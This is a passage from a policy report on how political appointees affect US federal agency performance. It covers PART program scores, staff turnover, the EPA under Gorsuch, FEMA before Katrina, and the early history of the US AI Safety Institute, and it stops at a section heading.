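| Purpose and design | 20% | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| Strategic planning | 10% | 71 | 70 | 66 |
| Management | 20% | 84 | 78 | 82 |
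| Results | 50% | 56 | 47 | 39 |
| Total | – | 70 | 64 | 59 |

These averages compare programs that also differed in other ways. Appointees ran more expensive programs, for example, and grant programs generally scored lower than research programs. Lewis used a regression to estimate the gap between programs that were similar in type, budget and several other respects, including the political conditions when they began. Programs under appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower, though the margin of error puts the gap anywhere from about 1 point to about 10. The gap was clearest for Senate-confirmed appointees. For noncareer executives it was about 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

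A gap of 5 or 6 points would move a program from the 90th percentile to about the 95th. When Lewis replaced the scores with OMB's five verbal grades, from "ineffective" to "effective", he found no significant difference between the two kinds of chief in his full models. Five grades carry less information than a 100-point scale, so a modest gap could easily go undetected.

Programs whose chiefs had fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, about twice the gap between programs run by career officials and those run by appointees. Few chiefs had fixed terms, and the agencies that Congress insulates may differ in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a chief's job security may matter as much as how the chief got the job.

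Lewis also looked for reasons for the gap. Of the career chiefs, 71 percent had worked in the bureau before leading it, compared with 25 percent of Senate-confirmed appointees. Career chiefs had also been in their posts longer, for an average of 38 months compared with 20 for the appointees. Earlier work in the bureau was associated with scores 4 to 6 points higher, and ten more months as chief with scores 2 to 2.5 points higher, although the benefit leveled off after seven to ten years.

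Appointees had more experience managing businesses and nonprofits, but this made no measurable difference. Chiefs who had worked in Congress or the White House scored about 13 to 15 points higher in one area, purpose and design, which included explaining clearly what a program was for. They had no such advantage in the total score.

### Were the grades political?

PART came from the budget office of a Republican president, and the grades may have reflected that office's politics. In Lewis's analysis, programs created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower. Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, estimated that programs in conservative agencies such as the Treasury scored 4 to 8 points higher than programs in liberal ones such as the Labor Department. The programs in conservative agencies may simply have worked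 better. The Obama administration dropped PART, so no one could check whether programs in liberal agencies would score higher under a Democrat.

Lewis replied that an imperfect measure can still be useful. Random mistakes in grading make a real gap harder to find, so they cannot explain why he found one. A bias against Democratic programs affects the comparison only if appointees ran more of those programs, and he could control for that. He also argued that if the Bush administration had manipulated the grades, it would have favored its own appointees, so the true gap would be larger than the one he measured.

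That last argument does not account for a pattern in Lewis's own research. Republican presidents put more appointees in liberal agencies, which OMB may have graded harshly. This could produce a gap even if appointees managed just as well as career officials. Lewis's 2007 controls for this were fairly rough, such as the party of the president under whom a program began. Gallo and Lewis used the experts' ratings of agencies instead, and the gap remained about 5 points. This makes political grading a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

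Appointees might also have wanted some programs to fail. If so, the gap should have been widest for programs that Democrats created when they controlled both Congress and the presidency. Lewis removed these programs from the analysis, and the gap grew.

In a survey in 2007 and 2008, only about 18 percent of the career executives who worked with PART said its scores generally or almost always reflected real differences between programs in their agency. Another 27 percent said they sometimes did, 37 percent said they rarely or never did, and the rest did not know. Gallo and Lewis repeated their analysis using only agencies where more than half of these executives thought the scores at least sometimes reflected real differences. Appointees' programs still scored nearly 7 points lower.

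Some executives also seem to have been better than others at the PART process itself, a skill that is harder to separate from good management. A chief with years in a bureau probably knows which documents an examiner wants to see and gets a higher score as a result, even if the program serves the public no better. This may account for part of the apparent benefit of experience.

### Appointees from the campaign

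If loyalty and patronage are different reasons for an appointment, they may have different drawbacks. Gallo and Lewis separated appointees who had worked for Bush's campaign or the national party from other appointees. By then OMB had graded 1,016 programs, about 98 percent of the federal total, and Gallo and Lewis found information about the managers of 977 of them.

Programs under former campaign staff averaged 55 points, compared with 69 under other appointees and 73 under career officials. After statistical controls, programs run by campaign or party appointees scored 9 to 13 points below those run by other appointees. Adding the usual gap between appointees and career officials puts them nearly 18 points below programs run by career officials, a difference of about one standard deviation.

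The estimate depends on very few people. Only eight managers had worked on the campaign staff, and adding former party workers brought the total to 16. Those 16 oversaw 84 programs, but programs under the same manager are not independent observations. When Gallo and Lewis averaged the scores for each manager, the difference was still about 13 points. When they compared managers within the same department, it shrank to between 4 and 6 points and was no longer clearly significant. They suspect both that poorly run departments attract patronage appointees and that those appointees help to make departments poorly run.

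A broader measure, which counted any newspaper mention of a campaign connection, covered about 18 percent of managers. It showed a significant difference only when the analysis left out programs nominally run by cabinet secretaries, who rarely manage a program day to day. The gap was then more than 8 points.

Presidents might send trusted people to rescue failing programs, so poor performance could lead to the appointment rather than result from it. Bush moved Margaret Spellings from the White House to the Education Department, where scores were very low, but he also sent Condoleezza Rice to the State Department, which did much better. Gallo and Lewis think a president who wanted to rescue a program would look for management skill, but the campaign appointees had weaker credentials than the others. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't directly test whether presidents chose these appointees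 to rescue failing programs.

The later study also weakens the earlier explanation for why appointees' programs received lower scores, so the evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for its cause. Scores still rose with a chief's time in the job, but by only 0.6 to 0.7 points a year. Previous experience in the agency made no significant difference, although it had been one of the main findings in 2007.

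### Checking appointees against outcomes

Revenue forecasts avoid some of these problems because researchers can compare each forecast with what the government later collected. *Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence* (Krause, Lewis and Douglas, 2006) makes this comparison for US state budget offices over 15 years. It groups the offices by how the director got the job and whether the staff had civil service protection or worked at will.

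| Director | Staff | Typical forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Career official | Civil service | Consistently too cautious |
| Political appointee | At will | Consistently too optimistic |
| Political appointee | Civil service | Among the most accurate |
| Career official | At will | Among the most accurate |

Offices that mixed appointees and career officials did best, however the two groups were combined. This suggests that the benefit came from people with different biases checking each other, not from career officials being generally more skilled. The result is the best evidence for the common view that agencies need some appointees.

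Similar studies of federal forecasters found less evidence that politicization affects performance. Lewis reports that two studies by Krause and Douglas found that agencies' institutional design made no difference to the accuracy of current-year forecasts. Krause and Corder found that OMB was more optimistic about some future years than the less politicized Social Security Administration. But OMB's optimism did not rise and fall with its number of appointees, so politicization may not be the cause. Forecasting also differs from many government tasks in having a correct answer that everyone eventually learns.

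Lewis (2024), a review for the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, describes several other measures of performance. Agencies with more appointees were slower to answer requests for information and paid more for contracts. Because such different measures agree, it is less likely that the PART results came only from faults in PART. But most of these studies compare agencies that already differ in many ways, and using another measure does not solve that problem.

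### Effects on career staff

Appointees can affect an agency through the career officials who work under them. If the best jobs always go to outsiders, an ambitious career official has less reason to master a subject that is useful only in that agency. Richardson (2019) studied this in *Politicization and Expertise*, using a survey of federal executives. Executives who saw more politicization in their agency were less likely to report investing in their expertise and more likely to say they planned to leave, according to Lewis.

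Richardson's result supports one of the main arguments for neutral competence. But the same people reported both the politicization and their response to it, so someone unhappy at work for other reasons might give negative answers about both. Also, not everyone who plans to leave does so.

Personnel records are a better guide to departures. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021) used records of federal careers from 1988 to 2011 and found that senior career officials were more likely to leave after a presidential election, especially at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose views differed from the new president's. They also found some evidence that departures at the top encouraged managers just below to stay, presumably in hope of promotion. An agency can therefore lose its most experienced people without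 its total staff changing much.

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They found that appointees entered and left government with presidents of their party, but that the civil service as a whole showed no such cycle. This does not necessarily conflict with the 2021 study, because an average for the whole workforce can hide a rise in departures among senior officials in certain agencies.

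Spenkuch, Teso and Xu then examined procurement officers, who manage government contracts. Some officers stayed in their jobs when the presidency changed parties, so the researchers could compare the same officer's work under a president of the officer's own party and under one of the other party. Cost overruns were higher by about 8 percent of the average overrun when the officer and the president were from different parties. Following the same people over time is better than comparing agencies, because an officer's training and basic ability don't change when a new president takes office.

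This is some of the best evidence that presidents have reason to complain about career staff. But the pattern seemed to come from lower morale rather than sabotage, and it applied whichever party held the White House. Replacing Democratic officers with Republicans would help a Republican president but create the same problem for the next Democratic one, and the new officers would have to learn the job.

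Vacancies in appointed posts can also harm an agency. Scholars estimate that important Senate-confirmed posts are vacant 20 to 25 percent of the time. Piper and Lewis (2023) studied the consequences in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*. According to Lewis's summary of this research, agencies with frequent vacancies at the top report less long-term planning and lower morale among executives. Other studies have found that a vacancy can occasionally raise morale by giving people lower down more authority.

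Lewis concludes that reducing the number of Senate-confirmed posts would be a fairly safe way to improve performance. An agency could then fill those posts with career officials or with appointees who do not need Senate confirmation. Using appointees would reduce vacancies without reducing politicization, so a president could support it without giving up control.

The closest evidence on at-will employment for career officials, as under Schedule Policy/Career, comes from states such as Texas, Georgia and Florida, which have removed civil service protection from some or all of their employees. Most of the research consists of surveys of personnel managers and employees. In several surveys, majorities said staff had become more responsive to elected officials, but no survey found a majority who said performance had improved. The surveys found some reports of patronage and little sign that people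 had become afraid to speak up. They were conducted only after the change, so they cannot show how opinions or performance shifted.

Most of this research does not cover upheaval like that since January 2025, which includes a sharp drop in career senior executives. Earlier studies of turnover mostly covered people who chose to leave after an ordinary election. The recent departures coincided with mass layoffs, a hiring squeeze and a rise in the number of appointees, so it will be difficult to isolate the effect of any one change. Researchers also lost a useful source of data when the personnel office canceled its annual employee survey in 2025.

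### Small technical offices

The PART results are averages across hundreds of programs, and scores differed far more among individual programs than between the two groups' averages. The standard deviation was about 18 points. If scores varied that much within each group, a randomly chosen program under an appointee would still outscore one under a career official about four times in ten. The average difference is therefore a weak basis for predicting how a new director will affect a particular office.

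The evidence is also weakest for small offices. Lewis lacked some data for many smaller and less prominent programs, and he advises caution in applying the results to them. He usually recorded the head of the bureau, who may be several levels above the person running a particular laboratory or test team. At NIST, that would be the agency's director, not the head of the AI center.

The effects of appointees are also hard to study in technical offices. If presidents avoid putting appointees where mistakes would do serious harm, there will be few cases to study, and those few will be unusual, perhaps because the president considered the office especially important or had found an exceptionally well-qualified loyalist. Research and development programs had the highest PART scores of any type. Lewis suggests this may be because politicians find their work hard to understand and so interfere less.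 Interference could increase once a president takes an interest in the subject.

PART would also miss much of what might change in a testing office. The results score depended heavily on the goals the program had set, so new leaders could change the goals, drop a line of research and still earn full marks. The score would not show whether the office had stopped looking for certain dangers or softened the wording of its reports. A check closer to the revenue studies would compare an office's findings on particular AI models with other laboratories' findings on the same models, before and after the office's leadership changed.

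## Before-and-after studies of agencies under new leadership

A before-and-after study follows one agency through a change of leadership. The agency keeps its statutes, its subject and most of its staff, so those features can't explain a shift in its work soon after a new chief arrives. Researchers can also check the order of events, such as whether the number of inspections fell before or after a budget cut. Comparing different agencies can't settle what appointees changed, because the agencies differ in so many ways.

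Much of this research covers Ronald Reagan's presidency. Reagan took up Nixon's strategy of governing through the agencies and used it more fully than any president before him.

### Separating appointments from budgets

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, examined seven agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years. They measured each agency's output at regular intervals and looked for shifts after elected officials used tools such as appointments and budgets. All seven agencies responded. New appointees had more influence than budgets, new laws, signals from Congress or reorganizations. Their 1994 book covers eight agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration, according to Blackwell's.

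Wood had already studied the EPA alone. Wood (1988), in *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, used a kind of model named after the statisticians George Box and George Tiao. It first estimates how a series behaves on its own, including any trend or seasonal pattern. It then adds a term for each political event, starting in the month of the event. In a simple version, the effect builds up like this:

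effect this month = ω + δ × effect last month

Here ω is the immediate change, and δ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is the share of last month's effect that carries over. Suppose an agency normally takes 100 enforcement actions a month, and a new chief arrives with ω = −10 and δ = 0.5. Actions are 10 below normal in the first month, 15 below in the second and 17.5 below in the third, and the drop levels off at 20. If δ were 0, the whole change would come at once. Researchers estimate both numbers from the data, so they can measure the speed of a shift as well as its size.

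The model can separate the effect of a new agency head from the effect of a budget cut only if the two happen at different times. Even then, one may depend on the other, as was the case at the EPA.

### The Environmental Protection Agency under Anne Gorsuch

Reagan wanted to relieve industry of environmental regulation. According to Golden's *What Motivates Bureaucrats?* (2000), the Clean Air Act was due for renewal in 1982, but the administration passed up the chance to rewrite it and worked through the EPA instead. In May 1981 Anne Gorsuch, a conservative former state legislator from Colorado, took over the agency. The White House personnel staff chose all but two of her senior appointees.

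The EPA's operating budget fell 23 percent, from $1.35 billion in fiscal 1981 to $1.04 billion in fiscal 1983, and OMB asked for another 9 percent cut the next year. Gorsuch had eliminated 3,200 jobs by September 1981, according to Mother Jones (2018). People disputed the size of the cuts even then. In the magazine Resources, one side put the staff loss at almost 20 percent, and the other objected to measuring budget cuts from a departing president's last request, which is usually inflated.

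Most agency heads defend their budgets, but Gorsuch testified in favor of the cuts. Richard Waterman, whom Golden quotes, thinks this took away a source of resistance that critics in Congress could have rallied around. If he is right, the appointment caused part of what looks like an effect of the budget cuts.

Gorsuch reorganized the Office of Enforcement three times in 12 months. One reorganization abolished the office and scattered its staff, separating the lawyers from the engineers and scientists they worked with. Another left two appointees competing for authority over the same people. One former official estimated that the office lost at least six months of work, and a lawyer recalled having nothing to do because "all our files were in boxes somewhere." Golden found that people disagreed about the motive. Some thought the appointees wanted to slow enforcement, others that they wanted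 to centralize or streamline it, and others that they were incompetent.

Appointees also took over work that career officials had done. A dozen people could sign documents for Jimmy Carter's administrator, but under Gorsuch, only she and one close aide could sign them. Her staff kept "hit lists" of employees whose politics they distrusted. They demoted or transferred some of these employees, and the threat of this affected many more people.

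Congress at first approved large cuts for fiscal 1982, but it turned against Gorsuch over Superfund, the program for cleaning up toxic waste sites. Hugh Kaufman, a mid-level employee, complained that Superfund was not spending its money properly or quickly enough. When his superiors' response did not satisfy him, he gave documents to the *New York Times* and testified before Congress. Congress then investigated Rita Lavelle, the appointee in charge of Superfund, and eventually cited her for contempt. Gorsuch resigned on March 9, 1983.

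Reagan replaced her with William Ruckelshaus, who had been the EPA's first administrator under Nixon. Ruckelshaus chose his own team, many of whom had worked at the agency before. He promised to publish his staff's schedules and records of their phone calls, and told career officials he wanted more enforcement. He also brought them back into meetings and promoted someone from the hit lists. But OMB still reviewed the agency's rules, and opposition led by OMB director David Stockman made Ruckelshaus abandon a plan to reduce acid rain.

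### The enforcement record

Marketplace (2017) reports that the EPA's enforcement cases plummeted under Gorsuch, but Wood's monthly figures on air pollution from 1977 to 1985 complicate the simple explanation that the work stopped when a hostile chief arrived. The table is based on the graduate students' notes in Wikisum's *Wood*.

| Date | Event | Clean-air monitoring and enforcement |
|---|---|---|
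| January 1981 | Reagan takes office | Rises at once and stays high for several months |
| October 1981 | Fiscal 1982 begins, with large budget cuts | Falls |
| March 1983 | Gorsuch resigns | Jumps to its 1980 level and keeps rising |

Wood concluded that elected officials have limited influence over an agency that has ample resources and is eager to use them. EPA enforcement even rose in early 1981, although President Reagan wanted less of it. The staff may have hurried to finish cases before the new leaders could stop them, and some of the increase may have come from cases already well advanced under Carter.

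Yearly figures would have hidden this. Suppose an agency takes 100 actions a month in 1980, then 120 a month from January to September 1981 and 30 a month for the rest of the year. The monthly average for 1981 is 97.5, which shows a slight dip under the new president and hides the surge. When Wood converted the real data to yearly figures, the EPA also looked obedient.

These results seem to conflict with Wood and Waterman's finding that appointments matter more than budgets, since enforcement held up for months under new appointees and fell with the new budget. The 1983 rebound fits their finding better, because Gorsuch left in the middle of a budget year and enforcement jumped before a new annual budget could have paid for it. Congress was also demanding more enforcement by then, although Wood thought the increase was larger than those demands could explain. The EPA's experience probably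 shows that a new chief needs either the staff's cooperation or control of the money to change an agency's work quickly.

### How far career staff went along

Interviews can show what officials thought they were doing, which enforcement counts cannot. Golden interviewed 70 current and former career officials from four agencies, mostly in 1990 and 1991. About three-quarters had reached the Senior Executive Service. All had worked in their agencies before Reagan's election, so they could compare his appointees with earlier ones. Golden chose Reagan and these agencies because resistance seemed likely.

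Golden sorted the officials' behavior into four types, adapting a scheme from the economist Albert Hirschman. "Exit" meant leaving the agency. "Voice" meant any resistance from inside, from arguing with a superior to leaking or sabotage. "Loyalty" meant cooperating out of duty or agreement, and "neglect" meant cooperating because it was easiest or safest.

| Agency | How appointees took control | How career officials mostly responded |
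|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Kept sending proposed rules back for more work | Cooperated, with little argument and few departures |
| Food and Nutrition Service | Gave work to a small inner circle and outside consultants | Cooperated, with little argument and few departures |
| Civil Rights Division, Justice Department | Took cases from career lawyers and argued them themselves | Argued first, then complied, though many left |
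| EPA under Gorsuch | Excluded staff from decisions, transferred some and reorganized enforcement | Cooperated, but many left the enforcement office |

Golden found little sabotage or leaking by career officials in any of the four agencies. At the Food and Nutrition Service, appointees and consultants did most of the leaking. Career officials usually said that their job was to give advice and then carry out the decision. The head of the EPA's noise pollution office thought its work was important, but he closed the office when appointees told him to and concentrated on finding other jobs for his staff. Another EPA official disliked cost-benefit analysis and wanted less lead in gasoline whatever the cost, but that official's analysis of the lead rule was so good that OMB used it as a model for other agencies.

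Staff went along with new leadership partly out of duty, but also because they feared for their careers. Those who were kept out of meetings had nothing to leak and few decisions to influence. Lawyers at the Civil Rights Division were more willing to argue because arguing was part of their profession.

Ruckelshaus's return gave Golden a second before-and-after comparison. EPA officials who had kept quiet under Gorsuch began to argue openly again, and they still carried out decisions they disliked. Some staff had doubts about the new method Ruckelshaus introduced for weighing health risks against costs, but none of the people Golden interviewed complained about it. Golden concludes that respect and a fair hearing influenced officials' behavior more than agreement about policy did.

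Their earlier silence had a cost. One official blamed the career staff for failing to warn Lavelle before her conduct became public.

Golden relied on what officials said several years later about their own conduct, and they had reason to describe themselves as dutiful. To reduce this problem, Golden promised them anonymity, asked about their colleagues as well, and checked the answers with outside observers. One official admitted lying to Congress to protect an appointee, which suggests that at least some were candid.

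These interviews are still hard to reconcile with the surge in enforcement that Wood found. One of Golden's interviewees said that the EPA's top career officials had begun preparing for Reagan's policies before he took office. Both accounts could be true if senior officials in Washington adapted while lower-level or regional staff kept bringing cases. Golden acknowledges that the cooperation may not have extended to those staff. Kaufman and two other well-known EPA dissenters worked below the senior ranks, and Rosemary O'Leary found pockets of resistance in other parts of the government.

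More recent accounts also disagree about how much officials resisted Trump during his first term. *How Bureaucrats deal with political chaos above* (Grossmann 2024) reports Jaime Kucinskas's finding that resistance was limited and ineffectual, even among officials alarmed by his actions. *Tales From the Swamp*, published by the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda, argues that career staff did resist him.

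### The Federal Emergency Management Agency before Katrina

FEMA, which coordinates disaster relief, won praise for much of the 1990s and then failed badly when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Bill Clinton's FEMA director, James Lee Witt, had run emergency services in Arkansas for four years. George W. Bush first appointed Joe Allbaugh, his former campaign manager, and then Michael Brown, a lawyer who had worked for the International Arabian Horse Association. The Nation's *Bush's Witt-less FEMA*, an opinion piece from the time, attributes the agency's decline mainly to this difference in the directors' backgrounds.

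According to Lewis, FEMA had two to three times as many appointees as other agencies its size, partly because of patronage. Citing studies by academics, Congress and the press, he argues that this structure made the agency less competent, less responsive and eventually harder for the president to control. Many experienced career officials left while Allbaugh was director, from 2001 to 2003, according to a study by Gallo and Lewis quoted in The Wilson Quarterly (2013).

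The rival explanation is the creation of the Department of Homeland Security. In 2003 FEMA, with about 2,500 employees, became part of a department of 180,000 that focused mainly on terrorism. FEMA's director no longer ranked close to a cabinet secretary. In a news story that OpEdNews (2005) reposted soon after Katrina, current and former employees said experienced colleagues had left because of both the move and the appointees.

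The timing gives Lewis's explanation some support. Allbaugh led FEMA mostly before the move, so the move cannot explain all the departures under him, although some people may have left in anticipation of it. After 2003 both causes were present, and FEMA's record alone does not show how much each contributed. The Coast Guard, a partial comparison, joined the same department in the same year under career officers, and its rescues after Katrina won wide praise. But it had its own ships and helicopters and a much narrower task, so its success does not show that FEMA would have coped under career leadership.

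FEMA also has no equivalent of the EPA's monthly enforcement series. Disasters are rare and differ greatly in size, and their outcomes depend heavily on state and local governments. Katrina would have strained the agency under Witt as well. FEMA's staffing and rank before the storm are therefore better evidence than the death toll or the damage of what the leadership had changed.

### Measures of a change in direction

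The EPA and FEMA cases suggest five things to record when an agency gets new leaders. Together they help show whether the agency has been reoriented, meaning it now works on different things or for different people. Ideally the records begin at least a year before the leadership changes.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Tests, inspections, cases or rules each month, by subject | Staff can keep the total up by choosing easier work |
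| Staffing | Who leaves, how experienced they were and who takes over their duties | A steady headcount can hide the loss of specialists |
| Budget | Money actually spent on each program | Budget requests and announcements may never become spending |
| Audience | Whom the leaders meet, and who requests and uses the work | Official calendars leave out informal contacts |
| Publication | What the agency publishes, how quickly and after whose edits | Unpublished work looks the same as work that nobody did |

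According to High Country News, Gorsuch called it "bean counting" to measure the EPA's success by the number of enforcement actions instead of what they achieved. This is a fair criticism, since a hundred small fines may do less for air quality than one settlement with a large polluter. But a new chief who wants better results should be able to say which results to count. A drop in every kind of enforcement, with no sign of cleaner air, would be hard to defend as an improvement in quality.

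A change in whom an agency's leaders talk to may appear before a change in what the agency produces. One former EPA official told Golden that under Gorsuch, the only real exchange about the agency's work was between Gorsuch and industry. Her successor, Ruckelshaus, made schedules public, so an outsider could have checked whether that was still true.

Changes to an agency's publications also need careful interpretation, because an edit can be made for reasons unrelated to policy. Gorsuch once had her assistants rewrite a guidance document because she thought it was too long, though she had no objection to its policy. To find out whether new leaders have changed what an agency tells the public, a reader would have to compare drafts with final versions, or at least reports on the same subject from before and after the leaders arrived.

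### When the outside world changes too

Before-and-after studies compare an agency with itself, but other conditions can change at the same time as its leadership. The United States was in a recession from July 1981 to November 1982, which covers much of Gorsuch's time at the EPA. Factories that cut production also pollute less, so enforcement might have fallen somewhat under any administrator. The administration also wanted states to take over more enforcement. When a state brings a case that the EPA would otherwise have brought, the EPA's count falls even if the polluter pays the same fine.

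Trends that began under an agency's previous leaders can look like the work of the new ones. Carter's appointees had already started to weigh the costs of new EPA rules and to let companies trade emissions, although they still aimed to reduce pollution. A researcher whose data began on Reagan's inauguration day would miss these earlier changes.

To separate the effect of new leaders from that of outside conditions, studies usually compare the agency with a similar one whose leaders did not change. Suppose the first agency's inspections fall from 100 a month to 60, while the second's fall from 100 to 85. If inspections would have fallen equally at both agencies without the new leaders, those leaders account for about 25 of the 40 lost inspections, and outside conditions account for the other 15. Nobody can check that assumption directly, but similar trends in the years before the change in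 leadership make it more believable.

A comparison is harder to find for an office with an unusual task. State environmental agencies could serve as a rough check on the EPA, but a small office testing a new technology may have no close counterpart in the country. The technology may also change so quickly that last year's tests are obsolete. Researchers can instead compare the office with laboratories abroad or in private companies. If the office stops running a test, the technology is the likelier cause when these laboratories drop the same test that year, and the new leadership becomes a better explanation when they keep running it.

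## The AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2023 to 2025

The US AI Safety Institute suits a before-and-after study because both administrations put their plans for it in writing. Biden's commerce secretary announced the institute in November 2023, and Trump's commerce secretary announced its new name and tasks in June 2025. Orders, budgets, agreements and test reports from those years show roughly when each part of its mission changed.

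### How the Biden administration created the institute

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.1 of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave much of the safety work to the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The secretary had 270 days to write guidelines for developing safe AI, extend NIST's framework for managing AI risks to cover generative AI, and begin work on benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm. The secretary also had to write procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The section did not mention a new institute.

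Section 4.2 told the secretary to require reports from developers of the most powerful models under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defense. Companies would have to disclose their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and their red-team test results. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

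The department created the institute to organize its share of this work. The Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) announced it on November 1, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at an AI safety summit in Britain with Vice President Kamala Harris. The institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. It would help develop standards for safety, security and testing, and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also give researchers places to test for emerging risks and work with similar institutes in allied countries.

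Congress passed no law founding the institute, but it did provide money. The fiscal 2024 spending law included up to $10 million to set it up, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. The sum was small, but two Democratic and two Republican senators praised the decision in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, so the institute had supporters in both parties before Trump returned to office.

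Raimondo chose the institute's first leaders in February 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, came from the White House's National Economic Council. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* describes her as a driving force behind the domestic parts of Biden's order. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was a senior research scientist at NIST who had led work on its AI risk framework. Raimondo had put someone from the president's own staff in charge and a NIST scientist in the main technical post, as Moe would expect under a president from either party. Kelly said her first priority was to carry out the tasks in Biden's order, though she also hoped to make the institute a long-term asset for the country.

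Within a year of the order, the institute had a consortium of about 280 members, according to the Department of Commerce. The department also reported that in May 2024 Raimondo published a strategy for the institute and announced plans for a global network of safety institutes, which would meet near San Francisco, where the institute had recently opened an office.

On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as memoranda of understanding that would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would study the models' capabilities and risks together, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The companies joined voluntarily, and the institute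 could not block or delay a release.

In late 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The institutes measured how well the models could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development. They also tried to get past Claude's safeguards against harmful requests. These tests covered much less than the founding announcement had promised. They did not measure bias, for example, so narrowing the written mission later would not necessarily change what the testers did.

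The institute also led the interagency Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. Its founding members in November 2024 included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the members would work together on tests for dangers such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Much of the institute's work was therefore already about national security when Trump took office.

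### New orders and an empty director's chair

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. Its opening section criticizes Biden's policies on diversity, the border and climate, and gives no reason for revoking the AI order in particular.

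The revocation ended the presidential instruction behind the reporting requirement, so the government had only what companies chose to share. It mattered less for the guidelines, because NIST's 270-day deadline for them had passed the previous July. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the revocation also left the institute in place. The institute rested on the department's general powers, not on the order.

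Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). The order called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and for an action plan within 180 days.

The new order could have ended the institute, which Commerce had said publicly existed to support Biden's order. It did not name the institute, but it required the president's science and technology assistant, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. If these White House officials found that an action conflicted with the new policy, the agency head was to suspend, revise or rescind it where the law allowed. This is centralization in Moe's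 sense, since the White House would decide which of the agencies' AI work fitted the president's aims.

Kelly left on February 5. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to lead a private standards organization. Their departures left both the institute and NIST without a permanent leader while the administration's plans for the institute were still unclear, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025). New presidents normally replace officials at this level, so the departures are weak evidence of hostility to safety work.

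Later that month Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts would affect employees still on probation, which usually covers the first year in a federal job. Meyer warned that the cuts might end the institute, because most of its staff were that new. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the country would lose its "eyes and ears" on nuclear and biological risks from AI.

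Cutting probationary staff would not have shown that the administration opposed AI testing, because probation depends on when people were hired, whatever they work on, and the same plan threatened NIST staff who ran a semiconductor program. The figure of 500 was also a report of what officials intended, and the institute still existed in June. Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted a "light-touch" approach built on standards.

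### New terms for research partners

The clearest early change in the institute's instructions came in March 2025, when it issued a new cooperative agreement for outside scientists. WIRED compared the agreement with the previous version. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, EMEA Tribune's repost of the WIRED report, says that the new version no longer lists "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills members should have, and that it omits work on authenticating content, tracking its origin and labeling synthetic material.

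The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to find and fix model biases related to gender, race, age or wealth, according to B&T. The new one asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness." Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, noticed the resemblance to Trump's January order, whose one-sentence statement of policy includes both "human flourishing" and "economic competitiveness." The wording had passed from the order to an agreement several levels below the White House in under two months.

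*Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported in April that the directive was raising questions about how NIST would study AI, given how carefully the agency had guarded its apolitical reputation. Supporters of the change could answer that the earlier agreement also had a political slant, since people disagree about what counts as fair. But a request to reduce ideological bias is hard to carry out unless someone defines a neutral answer. And measuring whether a model treats people differently by race or sex is ordinary testing, whatever policy follows.

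The agreement is good evidence of what the government asked its partners to do, but weaker evidence of what the institute's own testers did, because those testers had other instructions and worked with the companies under separate agreements.

### The statement of June 3, 2025

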